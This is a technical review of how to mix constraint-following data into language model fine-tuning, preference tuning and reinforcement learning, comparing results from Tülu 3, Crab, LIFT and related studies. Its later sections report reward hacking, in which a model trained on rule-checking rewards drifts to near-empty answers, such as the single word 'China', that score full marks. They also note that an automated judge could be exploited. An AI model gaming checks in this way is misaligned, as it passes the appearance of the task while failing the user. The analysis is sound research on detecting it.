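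A developer who generated training data by having DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solve constrained problems would collect many more wrong solutions than one who used QwQ-32B. A filter that checked only the constraints would not remove them.

#### Crab and Conifer

Constraint back-translation takes responses from existing datasets and fits constraints to them, so it doesn't need to generate responses under constraints. Qi and colleagues used it to build Crab, a dataset of 13,500 examples with an average of 7.1 constraints each. For Conifer, by contrast, GPT-4 wrote the responses under constraints.

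Both teams mixed their data with ShareGPT, trained Mistral-7B on it and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 gives these results:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crab, SFT | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Crab, SFT and DPO | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Conifer, SFT and DPO | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Crab against Conifer directly, both after DPO | 60.6 | 63.5 |

The first three rows compare each model with GPT-4 Turbo. After DPO, Crab leads Conifer by one point when length is controlled, which is too small to mean much. The gap in raw win rate is larger, but the length correction removes most of it. After SFT alone, Crab's 13.3 is also close to the 12.5 that Sun and colleagues reported for Conifer.

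The direct comparison is more convincing, because a length-controlled win rate of 60.6 percent over 805 instructions is far from an even split. Adherence was similar. Crab scored 51.6 on loose IFEval after SFT, and Conifer scored 49.7 when Qi and colleagues retrained it on the same version of Mistral. So Crab apparently produced better chat answers without giving up much adherence.

Better responses are a plausible reason, but the two recipes differ in other ways. Crab's training included a reverse task, in which the model reads an instruction and a response and predicts the constraints. The seed datasets also differ. A cleaner test would use one set of prompts and train three models:

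- one on plain prompts with freely written responses
- one on the same responses, with back-translated constraints added to the prompts
- one on those constrained prompts, with new responses written to satisfy them

Any difference between the last two would come from the responses, because their prompts are identical.

Back-translation has its own weaknesses. Crab did clearly worse than Conifer on FollowBench's style constraints, probably because the original responses varied little in style. Qi and colleagues also looked for seed responses of more than 300 words, so strict limits such as "under 50 words" are likely to be rare. Errors in the original responses carry over too. One example in their paper explains a Rubik's Cube algorithm using a move that doesn't exist. Its back-translated constraints also require every word to have at least 15 characters, which the response violates. They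 found little noise in a manual check of 50 examples, but checking both the constraints and the answers is still sensible.

Fine-tuning on a mix of Crab and ShareGPT did not appear to seriously damage reasoning or knowledge. Compared with untuned Mistral-7B, the SFT model scored lower on MMLU (59.8 vs. 62.3) but higher on GSM8K (46.6 vs. 37.2). DPO on UltraFeedback then lowered GSM8K to 34.0. A developer who tested only the final model might have blamed the constraint data for a loss that appeared during general preference tuning. The comparison doesn't isolate Crab's effect, however, because it includes no model trained on ShareGPT alone.

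### Forgetting in a model that is already tuned

Many developers start from a released chat model instead of a base model. That model has already had extensive training in chat, reasoning and following constraints, often on data that the developer can't get. Further SFT on a narrow or weak dataset can undo some of that training.

In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several chat models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 simple instructions, and on 4,000 examples of their own that each combine several skills. One of their tests, WildBench, uses difficult requests from real users, and its scores can be negative.

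| Starting model | Test | Before | After 52,000 Alpaca examples | After 4,000 multi-skill examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MT-Bench | 6.94 | 5.04 | 7.35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 27.9 | 9.4 | 35.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MT-Bench | 6.63 | 4.03 | 6.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WildBench | 45.4 | −11.4 | 45.7 |

The same Alpaca data raised the MT-Bench scores of base models, from 2.04 to 4.13 for Llama-3-8B and from 3.44 to 3.79 for Mistral-7B. After Alpaca training, the Mistral chat model scored 4.03, barely above the base model with the same training, so it had lost nearly all of its initial advantage.

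Alpaca is general data, so this result isn't evidence that constraint data causes forgetting. It also doesn't separate forgetting from the effect of training on poor responses, because the models were learning to imitate short answers from an older language model. The 4,000-example set differed in both quality and size, and training on 4,000 Alpaca examples would have helped to separate their effects.

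*RedStar* (2025) gives a rough idea of how the amount of narrow data affects general ability. As the number of long reasoning examples grew from zero to a million, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on HelloBench, a test of general ability, fell from 83.2 to 37.6. A 14-billion-parameter model's score fell more gradually. *RedStar* attributes the difference to the smaller model's limited capacity, but it tested only these two sizes.

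SFT on actual constraint data may add little to what a model can already do. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, made a dataset of 13,570 constraint instructions and added 6,430 mathematics and science problems to protect general ability. As a baseline for their reinforcement-learning method, they ran SFT on two already tuned models, using responses written by larger models. CFBench, which appears in the table, is another benchmark for requests with several constraints.

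| Model | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9 | 47.0 | 55.1 |
| After SFT | 74.5 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| After SFT | 62.7 | 35.0 | 39.2 |

Both IFEval gains could be due to chance, and the other four scores all fell, most of them slightly. But on base models, constraint data has raised IFEval scores by tens of points. A developer who controls the whole pipeline should therefore include constraint data in the first SFT mixture rather than add a later SFT stage for it. Anyone starting from a released chat model should include the unchanged model in every comparison, since it may be the best option.

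### Replay

Replay means including earlier or general examples in a later stage of training. If a stage has $C$ constraint examples and replay should make up a fraction $\rho$ of the data, the number of replayed examples is

$$R = \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho} C.$$

With 10,000 constraint examples, 10 percent replay takes about 1,100 examples and 75 percent takes 30,000. If all the replayed examples are general data, the constraint share is $1 - \rho$, so 10 percent replay leaves a constraint share of 90 percent, far higher than in the published SFT mixtures.

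The system in *ImproveAnyTask* starts with 10 percent replay examples when it detects a risk to existing abilities. It draws them from earlier training data or a separate pool and checks that the current model answers them correctly. If the original data isn't available, the starting model can answer a varied set of general prompts, and the developer can replay the good answers. This keeps the replayed examples close to the model's existing style.

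#### The ImproveAnyTask run

In the 100-hour IFEval run on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the system tried two amounts of replay from the same checkpoint. The first three rounds had built up a mixture of 69,900 examples. Before filtering, it contained about 30,000 persona-based constraint examples, 24,000 responses selected with scoring rubrics, and 16,000 examples from another instruction dataset.

| Round | Started from | Training data | Examples | Strict IFEval |
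|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Round 2 | The broad mixture | 69,900 | 74.72 |
| 4 | Round 3 | 23,400 targeted, 13,000 replayed | 36,299 | Below 74.72 |
| 5 | Round 3 | All 69,900, plus 23,750 targeted | 93,000 | |
| 6 | Round 5 | Round 5's mixture, plus 14,524 targeted | 107,000 | |
| 7 | Round 6 | Constraint examples with reasoning and checks | 20,000 | 85.18 |
| 8 | Round 7 | Round 7's data, plus more on exact counts and wording | 24,500 | 83.00 |

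For round 4, the system identified constraints that the model often missed, such as keyword counts, sentence counts and punctuation, and generated examples for them. A program confirmed that the answers met the constraints. Replay data made up about 36 percent of the mix, but the score still fell.

The system then discarded that model and went back to round 3. This time it kept the entire broad mixture and added the targeted examples, which raised replay to about 75 percent. It built round 6 on the resulting model, which its rules allow only if the validation score rises.

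More replay is one explanation for round 5's better result, but other settings also changed. Round 4 used half the learning rate of round 5. A lower rate usually reduces forgetting, so it doesn't easily explain the fall in round 4, but it could have left the model undertrained on the new examples. Every round made three passes over its data in batches of 128, which gives about 850 updates in round 4 and 2,180 in round 5. Round 5 also trained the model further on the old mixture, which might have helped even without targeted data.

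The later rounds make the case for replay less clear. The best score, 85.18, came after a round whose listed data included no replay of the broad mixture, only 2,575 reasoning traces from a larger model and about 18,000 verified answers with added explanations of how they met the constraints. The drop after training on round 8's narrower data amounts to only ten of the 459 test prompts and could be due to chance. The system also chose between models using just 82 validation prompts, so its choices were noisy.

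Throughout the run, IFEval measured only adherence to constraints, so it would not have shown whether the model became better or worse at chat and mathematics. The replayed data was also largely instruction-following data, so it mainly protected the model's ability to follow other kinds of constraint.

A proper test of replay would start several runs from the round 3 model, with the same learning rate and the same number of passes over the targeted data. The first run would use no replayed examples, the second would use 13,000, and the third would use all 69,900. A fourth run, on the 69,900 alone, would show how much of any improvement comes from extra training on those examples. The evaluation should cover chat, mathematics and knowledge as well as IFEval.

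Too much replay can waste the training. In another *ImproveAnyTask* run, on a test of graduate-level knowledge, one attempt used 15,000 examples and failed to improve the model, which already got 89 percent of them right. Therefore, when adding replay, it's better to keep the number of constraint examples constant and let the stage grow, as the system did in round 5.

### Dual-stage mixed fine-tuning

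Dual-stage mixed fine-tuning, which Dong and colleagues proposed, uses very little replay. It suits skills that need a lot of data but might interfere with chat:

1. Train the model on all the specialised data, which in their case was mathematics and code.
2. Continue training on the general chat data, mixed with a small fraction $k$ of the specialised data.

The experiments compared two-stage training with replay against training on a single mixture of all the data, and against the same two stages without replay. The main setting, $k = 1/256$, replayed about 508 mathematics and code examples among 86,000 conversations, or 0.6 percent of the second stage.

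| Training | GSM8K, 7B | MT-Bench, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | MT-Bench, 13B | GSM8K, 33B | MT-Bench, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mixture | 47.5 | 5.76 | 50.9 | 5.73 | 56.7 | 6.07 |
| Two stages, no replay | 32.6 | 6.02 | 40.5 | 5.93 | 44.2 | 6.43 |
| Two stages with replay | 41.9 | 6.08 | 46.5 | 6.03 | 56.4 | 6.73 |

Those 508 examples recovered 9.3 points on GSM8K for the 7-billion-parameter model and 12.1 for the largest one. They probably kept the models using what they had learned in the first stage, since such a small set can't have taught much new mathematics.

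The gain over a single mixture is less certain. At 7 billion parameters, the two-stage method raised MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, by 0.32 points but lowered GSM8K by 5.6 points. At 33 billion, it raised MT-Bench by 0.66 points and barely lowered GSM8K. Dong and colleagues also found that raising $k$ from 1/256 to 1/4 improved the specialised skills but worsened chat, so the best value of $k$ depends on which matters more.

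None of these runs used constraint data. To apply the method, a developer could put constraint examples in the first stage with mathematics and code, then replay a sample of all three during the chat stage. A fraction of 1/256 would probably be too small for constraints, because it would keep only 117 of 30,000 examples, or about four for each of 30 constraint types. A fraction of 1/16 would keep 1,875, which is a more reasonable starting point. But constraint following seems to need much less data than mathematics, so a single mixture is simpler and should come first. The two-stage method is worth trying if that mixture hurts chat.

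### Checking gradients for conflict

Developers can also look for conflicts before they train. The gradient of the loss on an example gives the direction in which changing the model's weights would increase that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If $g_s$ is the average gradient of a candidate dataset and $g_x$ is the gradient for some other example $x$, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the dataset changes the loss on $x$ by about

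$$\Delta L_x \approx -\eta \, (g_x \cdot g_s).$$

The step also lowers the loss on $x$ if the product is positive, and raises it if the product is negative.

The check in *ImproveAnyTask* turns this into a score for each candidate dataset:

1. Collect up to 32 correct answers to problems that the model currently fails, and average their gradients. The result, $g_{\text{fix}}$, represents what the model should learn.
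2. For up to four categories that need protection, take up to 16 examples each that the model already answers correctly. Their average gradients are $g_1, g_2$ and so on.
3. Average the gradients of up to 128 examples from the candidate dataset to get $g_s$.
4. Compute the score

$$S = \cos(g_s, g_{\text{fix}}) + \beta \min_j \min\left(0, \cos(g_s, g_j)\right).$$

The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The last term penalizes the worst conflict with a protected category and is zero if there is no conflict. The system sets $\beta$ to 1. Suppose constraint set A has a cosine of 0.30 with the desired corrections but −0.20 with mathematics, and set B has 0.22 and −0.03. Their scores are 0.10 and 0.19, so B is the better choice even though A is closer to the corrections.

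The system computes gradients for only a small part of the last two layers, so the check takes minutes rather than the hours needed for a training run. If a conflict appears, the developer can choose another dataset, replay examples from the category at risk or lower the learning rate.

There is modest evidence that this helps. Across six tasks, with two runs per task, models from the full system averaged 58.99, compared with 58.03 without the conflict penalty and 56.21 without the score. On IFEval alone, the three versions performed nearly the same, at 83.66, 83.76 and 83.33.

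These experiments trained a separate model for each task, and the protected categories were parts of that same task, so they don't show that the check would protect chat while a model learns constraints. For that purpose, the protected examples should come from chat, mathematics and knowledge. The estimate also holds only for a small training step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Averaging can also hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. The check takes little compute and can help reject a bad dataset, but the trained model still needs testing.

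### When reasoning training lowers adherence

Conversely, reasoning data can weaken constraint adherence. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 long mathematics solutions. Its average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6 to 23.1, but the share of MathIF problems on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0 to 7.9 percent. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, without SFT first, raised the average to 28.4 and lowered that share to 10.5 percent.

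*RedStar* also found a large gap on IFEval. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 80.2 on the strict prompt-level measure, while *RedStar*'s model, trained on long reasoning in code and mathematics, scored 55.5. QwQ-32B scored 41.4, but this must have been the preview version, since the final one came out two months after the paper. Ren and colleagues report 83.9 for QwQ-32B on the loose measure, so a strong reasoning model can also follow constraints well.

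Smaller amounts of reasoning training have hurt instruction following less. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), reinforcement learning for reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score only from 62.4 to 59.8. In *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), an initial round of reasoning training lowered the same model's IFEval score from 73.9 to 72.3, though its FollowBench score fell further, from 55.1 to 49.4.

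Some of the loss in instruction adherence comes from reasoning before the answer, and it can occur without further training. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) compared 14 models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and the prompt lowered IFEval scores for 13 of them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2 to 59.0. If a model follows instructions less well after reasoning training, its developer should therefore test it with reasoning switched off, if possible, before adding more constraint data.

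Fu and colleagues suspected that a long chain of reasoning leaves the constraints too far from the answer. When they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met all of them rose from 43.8 to 59.3 percent, but its rate of correct answers fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent.

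## Setting the share in preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Constraint data often makes up a much larger share of the later training stages than of SFT. In Tülu 3, it made up 3 percent of the SFT mixture, 35 percent of the preference pairs, and half of the reinforcement learning prompts. The benchmark columns below give the 8-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage.

| Stage | Constraint examples | All examples | Constraint share | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
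|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29,980 | 939,344 | 3.2% | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| Preference tuning | 96,212 | 271,409 | 35.4% | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| RLVR | 14,973 | 29,946 | 50.0% | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |

The AlpacaEval score nearly tripled in the stage with a 35 percent share, so a high share doesn't necessarily harm chat quality. But the table doesn't show that the best share rises from stage to stage, because Lambert and colleagues never varied the share on its own. The three percentages also measure different things.

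### Why a share from SFT does not carry over

In SFT, the model is given a complete response to imitate in every example, and it learns a little from almost all of them. In preference tuning and reinforcement learning, how much it learns from an example depends on what it can already do. Constraint data can therefore make up much of the dataset but contribute little to the learning, or the reverse.

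In preference tuning, let $m$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO objective. It measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The pair's weight in the next update is proportional to

$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, at $m = 0$, and the weight falls to about 0.05 at $m = 3$. If constraint pairs make up 35 percent of all pairs and reach an average margin of 3 while general pairs reach only 1, the constraint pairs have about 9 percent of the total weight. This can happen even if the model sees each pair only once, as in Tülu 3, because training on one pair also raises the margin on similar pairs.

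Response length matters less in preference tuning than in SFT. Lambert and colleagues used a variant of DPO that divides each log ratio by the length of the response, so a long answer doesn't dominate a short one. Pairs are therefore a better unit than tokens for measuring the share at this stage.

Reinforcement learning has a stronger version of the same effect. Many recent recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. Responses above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. If all of them pass the check, or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the prompt teaches nothing. With $G$ responses that each pass with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

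$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

In one example, a dataset is half constraint prompts and half mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt. If the model passes the constraint checks 95 percent of the time and solves the mathematics problems half the time, 56 percent of the constraint prompts and nearly all of the mathematics prompts give mixed groups, which contain both passing and failing responses. Constraint data then supplies about 36 percent of the useful prompts. If the pass rate on constraints rises to 99 percent, it supplies only 13 percent, even though the dataset is the same.

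*NebulaExp-8B* (2026) offers some support for choosing prompts by difficulty. Its experiments used 10,000 prompts, with mathematics, code and constraints at a ratio of 47 to 30 to 23, and estimated each prompt's difficulty from a few sampled responses. Training only on hard prompts worked best, and only on easy prompts worst. Removing the prompts that the model always or never solved also beat using the unfiltered set. The ratio between the three skills stayed the same, so the experiments don't show what share of constraint prompts works best.

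General data also has a different function in reinforcement learning. In SFT, a higher constraint share leaves fewer demonstrations of other skills. RLVR doesn't train on demonstrations, and a penalty on drifting from the starting model already protects that model's abilities to some degree. The greater danger is that answers to the constraint prompts themselves will get worse, because a program that counts keywords doesn't measure the quality of an answer. More mathematics prompts wouldn't correct that, since they reward the model only for solving mathematics.

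### Tülu 3's preference pairs

Three sets of pairs make up the constraint data in Tülu 3's preference mixture:

- **Augmented prompts (65,530 pairs).** Lambert and colleagues added constraints of IFEval's types to random instructions from their previous SFT mixture. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the preferred response, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected response.
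- **Persona prompts (19,890 pairs).** These start from constraint examples in the SFT data and use the relaxed-prompt method described earlier. For the table about the moon, relaxing the 20-word limit might give a rejected response that is a good table with explanations that are too long.
- **WildChat prompts (10,792 pairs).** These are real requests in which GPT-4 had found a constraint.

The 70-billion-parameter model's mixture leaves out the persona pairs and adds 82,783 general pairs from WildChat. Its constraint share is therefore lower, at 22.8 percent (76,322 of 334,302 pairs).

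Both shares are lower bounds because the mixtures also reuse 116,355 prompts from SFT. If 3.2 percent of those are constraint prompts, as in the SFT mixture, they add about 3,700 pairs and raise the shares to roughly 37 and 24 percent. Any constraints that users wrote in other general prompts would raise the shares further.

However, many of the augmented pairs may not teach the model to follow constraints. In a separate test, Lambert and colleagues generated more than 66,000 such pairs and kept only the roughly 26,000 whose preferred response passed the constraint checks, so about 60 percent of the preferred responses broke at least one constraint. If the augmented pairs in the final mixture fail at the same rate, only about 21 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model's pairs are constraint pairs whose preferred response meets every constraint, even if all the persona and WildChat pairs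 do. A pair can still help if its rejected response breaks more constraints, but three of GPT-4o's four ratings concern qualities other than adherence.

Lambert and colleagues compared two of these sets. Adding the persona pairs to a baseline mixture clearly raised IFEval and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks. Adding the 26,000 verified augmented pairs raised IFEval by only about one point and also slightly lowered the average. Using both sets gave the best IFEval score and a somewhat lower average. For the final 8-billion-parameter model, the team chose the persona pairs and the unverified augmented set.

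The smaller persona set probably helped more because the two responses in each of its pairs differ mainly in whether they meet one constraint. In the verified set, the filter checked only the preferred responses, so a rejected response may also meet the constraints. In that case, the model learns about some other difference, such as style.

Any drop in the average score from adding the persona constraint pairs is too small to establish. The best average among the published dataset combinations was 62.27, for a mixture without these pairs. Adding them gave 61.99, and the final recipe uses that combination. The 0.28-point gap is about as large as the spread between Tülu 3's SFT seeds. The published list also appears to contain the best combination twice, with averages of 62.27 and 61.25. If that isn't a misprint, results for a single mixture can differ by a full point. In another comparison,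 which started from reused SFT prompts alone, the persona constraint pairs raised the average. Persona pairs for mathematics and code didn't improve results on the benchmarks they targeted.

Preference tuning raised the smaller model's IFEval score by 8.3 points but the larger model's by only 0.5, from 82.1 to 82.6. The larger model's mixture had a lower share of constraint-focused data and no persona pairs, but the model also started more than nine points higher, so its small gain can't be attributed to the mixture.

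Pairs that differ in a single constraint are a sensible first addition to a new preference mixture. Without the augmented pairs, the persona set would have made up about 10 percent of the mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model. The comparisons suggest that this smaller share might have kept most of the benefit on IFEval, but Lambert and colleagues don't report testing this with the rest of the final mixture.

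#### The shortage of good pairs

Preference pairs for prompts with many constraints are difficult to collect. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer prompts with up to five constraints. The best model met every constraint on 26 percent of the prompts, and the weakest on 6 percent. Of the prompts that models answered correctly, 54 percent had only one constraint and 2 percent had five. Any preference set built this way will contain mostly easy prompts.

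They kept 31,751 prompts that each had one response that met every constraint and one that didn't. They then trained Tülu 3 models on those prompts with either DPO or GRPO.

| Starting model | Method | IFEval, strict | IFBench, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and preference tuning | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After SFT and preference tuning | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

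GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval with the same prompts. The gaps on IFBench were 3.4 and 1.3 points, which could be chance on a benchmark of 300 prompts. All four runs used constraint data only, so the differences come from the method and the starting model. A developer who finds a good share for DPO therefore can't assume that the same prompts will have the same effect in GRPO.

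### Tülu 3's reinforcement learning prompts

Tülu 3's RLVR mixture contains 14,973 constraint prompts, along with 7,473 problems from GSM8K's training set and 7,500 from MATH's. The even split between constraints and mathematics seems to result from the sizes of the available datasets, since Lambert and colleagues simply combined all three.

The model with 8 billion parameters gained 3.3 points on GSM8K (more than 40 problems) but only 1.3 points on IFEval (seven prompts), even though constraint prompts were twice as common as GSM8K prompts. The true gain on IFEval may be smaller, because the team picked the checkpoint partly for its IFEval score. AlpacaEval rose by one point and MMLU fell by half a point, changes small enough to be due to chance, while the safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The larger model barely changed on any of these measures.

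These gentle effects depended on stopping early enough. Over-optimization means that the reward keeps rising while the quality it should stand for falls. RLVR maximises

$$v(x, y) - \beta \, \text{KL}\left[\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $v$ is 10 for a response that passes and 0 for any other. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from that of the starting model. When Lambert and colleagues lowered $\beta$, the model drifted further, and its average over all benchmarks usually fell. One set of runs went the other way, with the highest average at the largest drift.

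Those tests used GSM8K prompts, so over-optimization is not specific to constraints. It also appeared with the full mixture. Some runs of the smaller model reached 84.8 on IFEval or 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other benchmarks, and the team chose a checkpoint with lower scores on both. A developer comparing shares should therefore choose checkpoints using a broader set of benchmarks than those rewarded in training.

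### Training on constraint prompts alone

Pyatkin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on constraint prompts alone, starting from Tülu 3's preference-tuned model. They added constraints to prompts from Tülu 3's SFT data and mostly used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The table compares the result with Tülu 3's own RLVR stage, which started from the same model.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
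|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After preference tuning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| Then RLVR, half constraint prompts | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Or RLVR, only constraint prompts | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

The constraint-only run improved adherence far more, including a 19-point gain on IFBench, whose constraint types it had not trained on. It also lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval win rate. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the 2.3-point drop there is probably real too. The changes on GSM8K and BBH could be due to chance. Pyatkin and colleagues call the harm to other benchmarks slight, which is fair for reasoning but not for chat.

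The contrast between the two RLVR runs can't be attributed entirely to the share, because the runs also differed in other ways. Tülu 3 used a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and trained for at most about 450 updates, while the constraint-only runs typically trained for around 2,000. The constraint-only prompts also had several constraints each and covered more constraint types. A half-and-half mixture trained for as many updates on equally demanding prompts might also have lost some chat quality.

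The cause seems to be that, after reinforcement learning, the model met more constraints but did the underlying task less well. Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from benchmark prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each model's responses answered what was left. The model scored higher before reinforcement learning than after it.

They also trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which had no prior general fine-tuning. It scored 87.8 on IFEval but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K. Without scores from before this training, the low results aren't evidence of a loss, but they show that a model can do well on IFEval and still be almost useless for chat.

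#### Adding a score for quality

One remedy is to keep the prompts and change the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human or AI preferences between responses. If $V$ is the reward from the constraint checks and $S$ the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7, \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

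They chose the threshold of 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. Suppose a prompt has one constraint worth one point. A good answer that meets the constraint scores 2, a poor answer that meets it scores 0.5, and any answer that breaks it scores 0. Any answer that meets the constraint still outscores one that breaks it, but the good one scores four times as much as the poor one.

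With this reward, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, only 1.9 points below its starting score. It scored 86.1 on IFEval, keeping about half of the gain on familiar constraints, and 30 on IFBench, keeping about a quarter of the gain on new ones. It trained for 1,100 steps with a different batch size, which may explain some of the smaller gain. Most of the drop in chat performance disappeared even though constraint prompts still made up the whole dataset.

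#### Seen and unseen constraint types

The choice of constraint types also matters. IFTrain, the training set that accompanies IFBench, has 29 constraint types that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on all 29 together with 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's own types. The mixture with all 25 scored highest on IFEval, but the number of IFEval types had much less effect on IFBench scores.

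In this experiment, IFEval's constraint types rose from 15 to 46 percent of all types, and the total variety rose too. Every prompt had constraints, so the experiment didn't vary the constraint share, but it shows how an experiment that did could mislead. If a developer raises the share by adding prompts with IFEval's constraint types, IFEval scores may rise while performance on new constraints barely changes.

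Three other experiments suggest ways to make constraint prompts more useful without adding more of them:

- **More constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints beat training with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.
- **Wider ranges.** Suppose the test sets limits of 1 to 20 sentences. Training only on limits of 20 to 40 gave lower IFEval scores than training on the test's range. A range that included the test's and went beyond it did as well or better.
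- **The right categories.** Leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval most. Leaving out letter case or format constraints made little difference.

Pyatkin and colleagues also mixed single-turn prompts with multi-turn ones, in which the user asks for a rewrite. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 54.8 on single-turn IFBench after training on the mix, 45.9 after training on single-turn prompts alone, and 34.7 after training on multi-turn prompts alone. On multi-turn IFBench, the scores were 72.9, 71.7 and 68.6, in the same order. The single-turn gain is large enough to try to reproduce, but the multi-turn differences are too small to matter.

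#### A claim of no general loss

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained on constraint prompts alone in *MulDimIF* and concluded that general performance did not suffer. They took requests from ShareGPT, added up to four kinds of constraint (content, format, language and length), and had students check every prompt and its verification code. They then ran GRPO on 7,906 of these prompts, with a reward equal to the number of constraints met. They trained two versions of Qwen3, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. The table gives the change in each score, in points.

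| Model | IFEval, strict | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +8.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +17.8 | +2.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | +4.3 | +7.7 | +3.1 | +0.2 | +2.4 | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | +3.3 | +0.8 | +1.2 | −1.9 | +7.9 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | +0.9 | +1.3 | −1.2 | +0.9 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
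| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.1 | +4.7 |

The claim is reasonably well supported for knowledge and mathematics, but the evidence for coding is less clear. Scores on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, fell by one point on average across the six models. The direct version of Qwen3-8B, however, solved 26 fewer of the 257 problems, too large a drop to be explained by the choice of problems. The same model's 7.7-point gain on MMLU is unlikely to reflect new knowledge, and both changes may come from how it presents its answers.

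The largest omission from Ye and colleagues' evaluation is a chat test such as AlpacaEval, so they could not have detected the kind of loss that Pyatkin and colleagues found. One of their own examples of better adherence gives cause for concern. The prompt asks how to pronounce "Gaza" in Arabic, with every word capitalised. After training, the response has the capitals, but its phonetic spelling wrongly starts with a "z".

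Their training was also short. They used each prompt once, in about 245 updates, roughly an eighth as many as in the constraint-only runs on Tülu 3. For most of the models, adherence on their own test set was still rising slowly at the end. A short run on constraint prompts may be fairly safe for reasoning, but these results don't extend to a run several times as long.

### What happens when the reward omits the task

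*LIFT* follows constraint-only training for longer and shows how it can go wrong. Its experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets, IFTrain and LIFT-Train. In IFTrain, the reward depends only on whether a program finds the constraints met. LIFT-Train asks for documents on a given topic. A typical task supplies an outline and sets constraints for individual sections. For example, the history section might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" three times and explain how the event began. Programs check the language and count the uses of the word, and a language model judges the content. Keeping to the outline earns 10 percent of the reward, and the other constraints earn the rest.

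The scores below are percentages after 180 steps. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are benchmarks of complex human-written instructions, and neither dataset was designed for them.

| Benchmark | Before | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

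Each dataset mainly improved the benchmarks that resemble it. The changes on the last two benchmarks are all under two points, too small to show that one dataset generalises better.

Response lengths are much stronger evidence. On held-out prompts, the IFTrain model's median response fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38 percent of its responses had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the 1911 Chinese revolution with no word repeated more than four times, it responded only "China" and earned full marks. With LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 534 words, and the model produced no such short, high-scoring responses.

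The two datasets differ in topics and format as well as reward. As a partial control, *LIFT* includes a run on tasks without outlines, which use plain prompts much like IFTrain's but still have their content judged. Response length did not drop in that run either, so judging the content is the most likely reason. Judging is not a complete safeguard, however. When people checked 305 responses, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 that they had rejected. A model trained for much longer than 390 steps might learn to exploit those mistakes.

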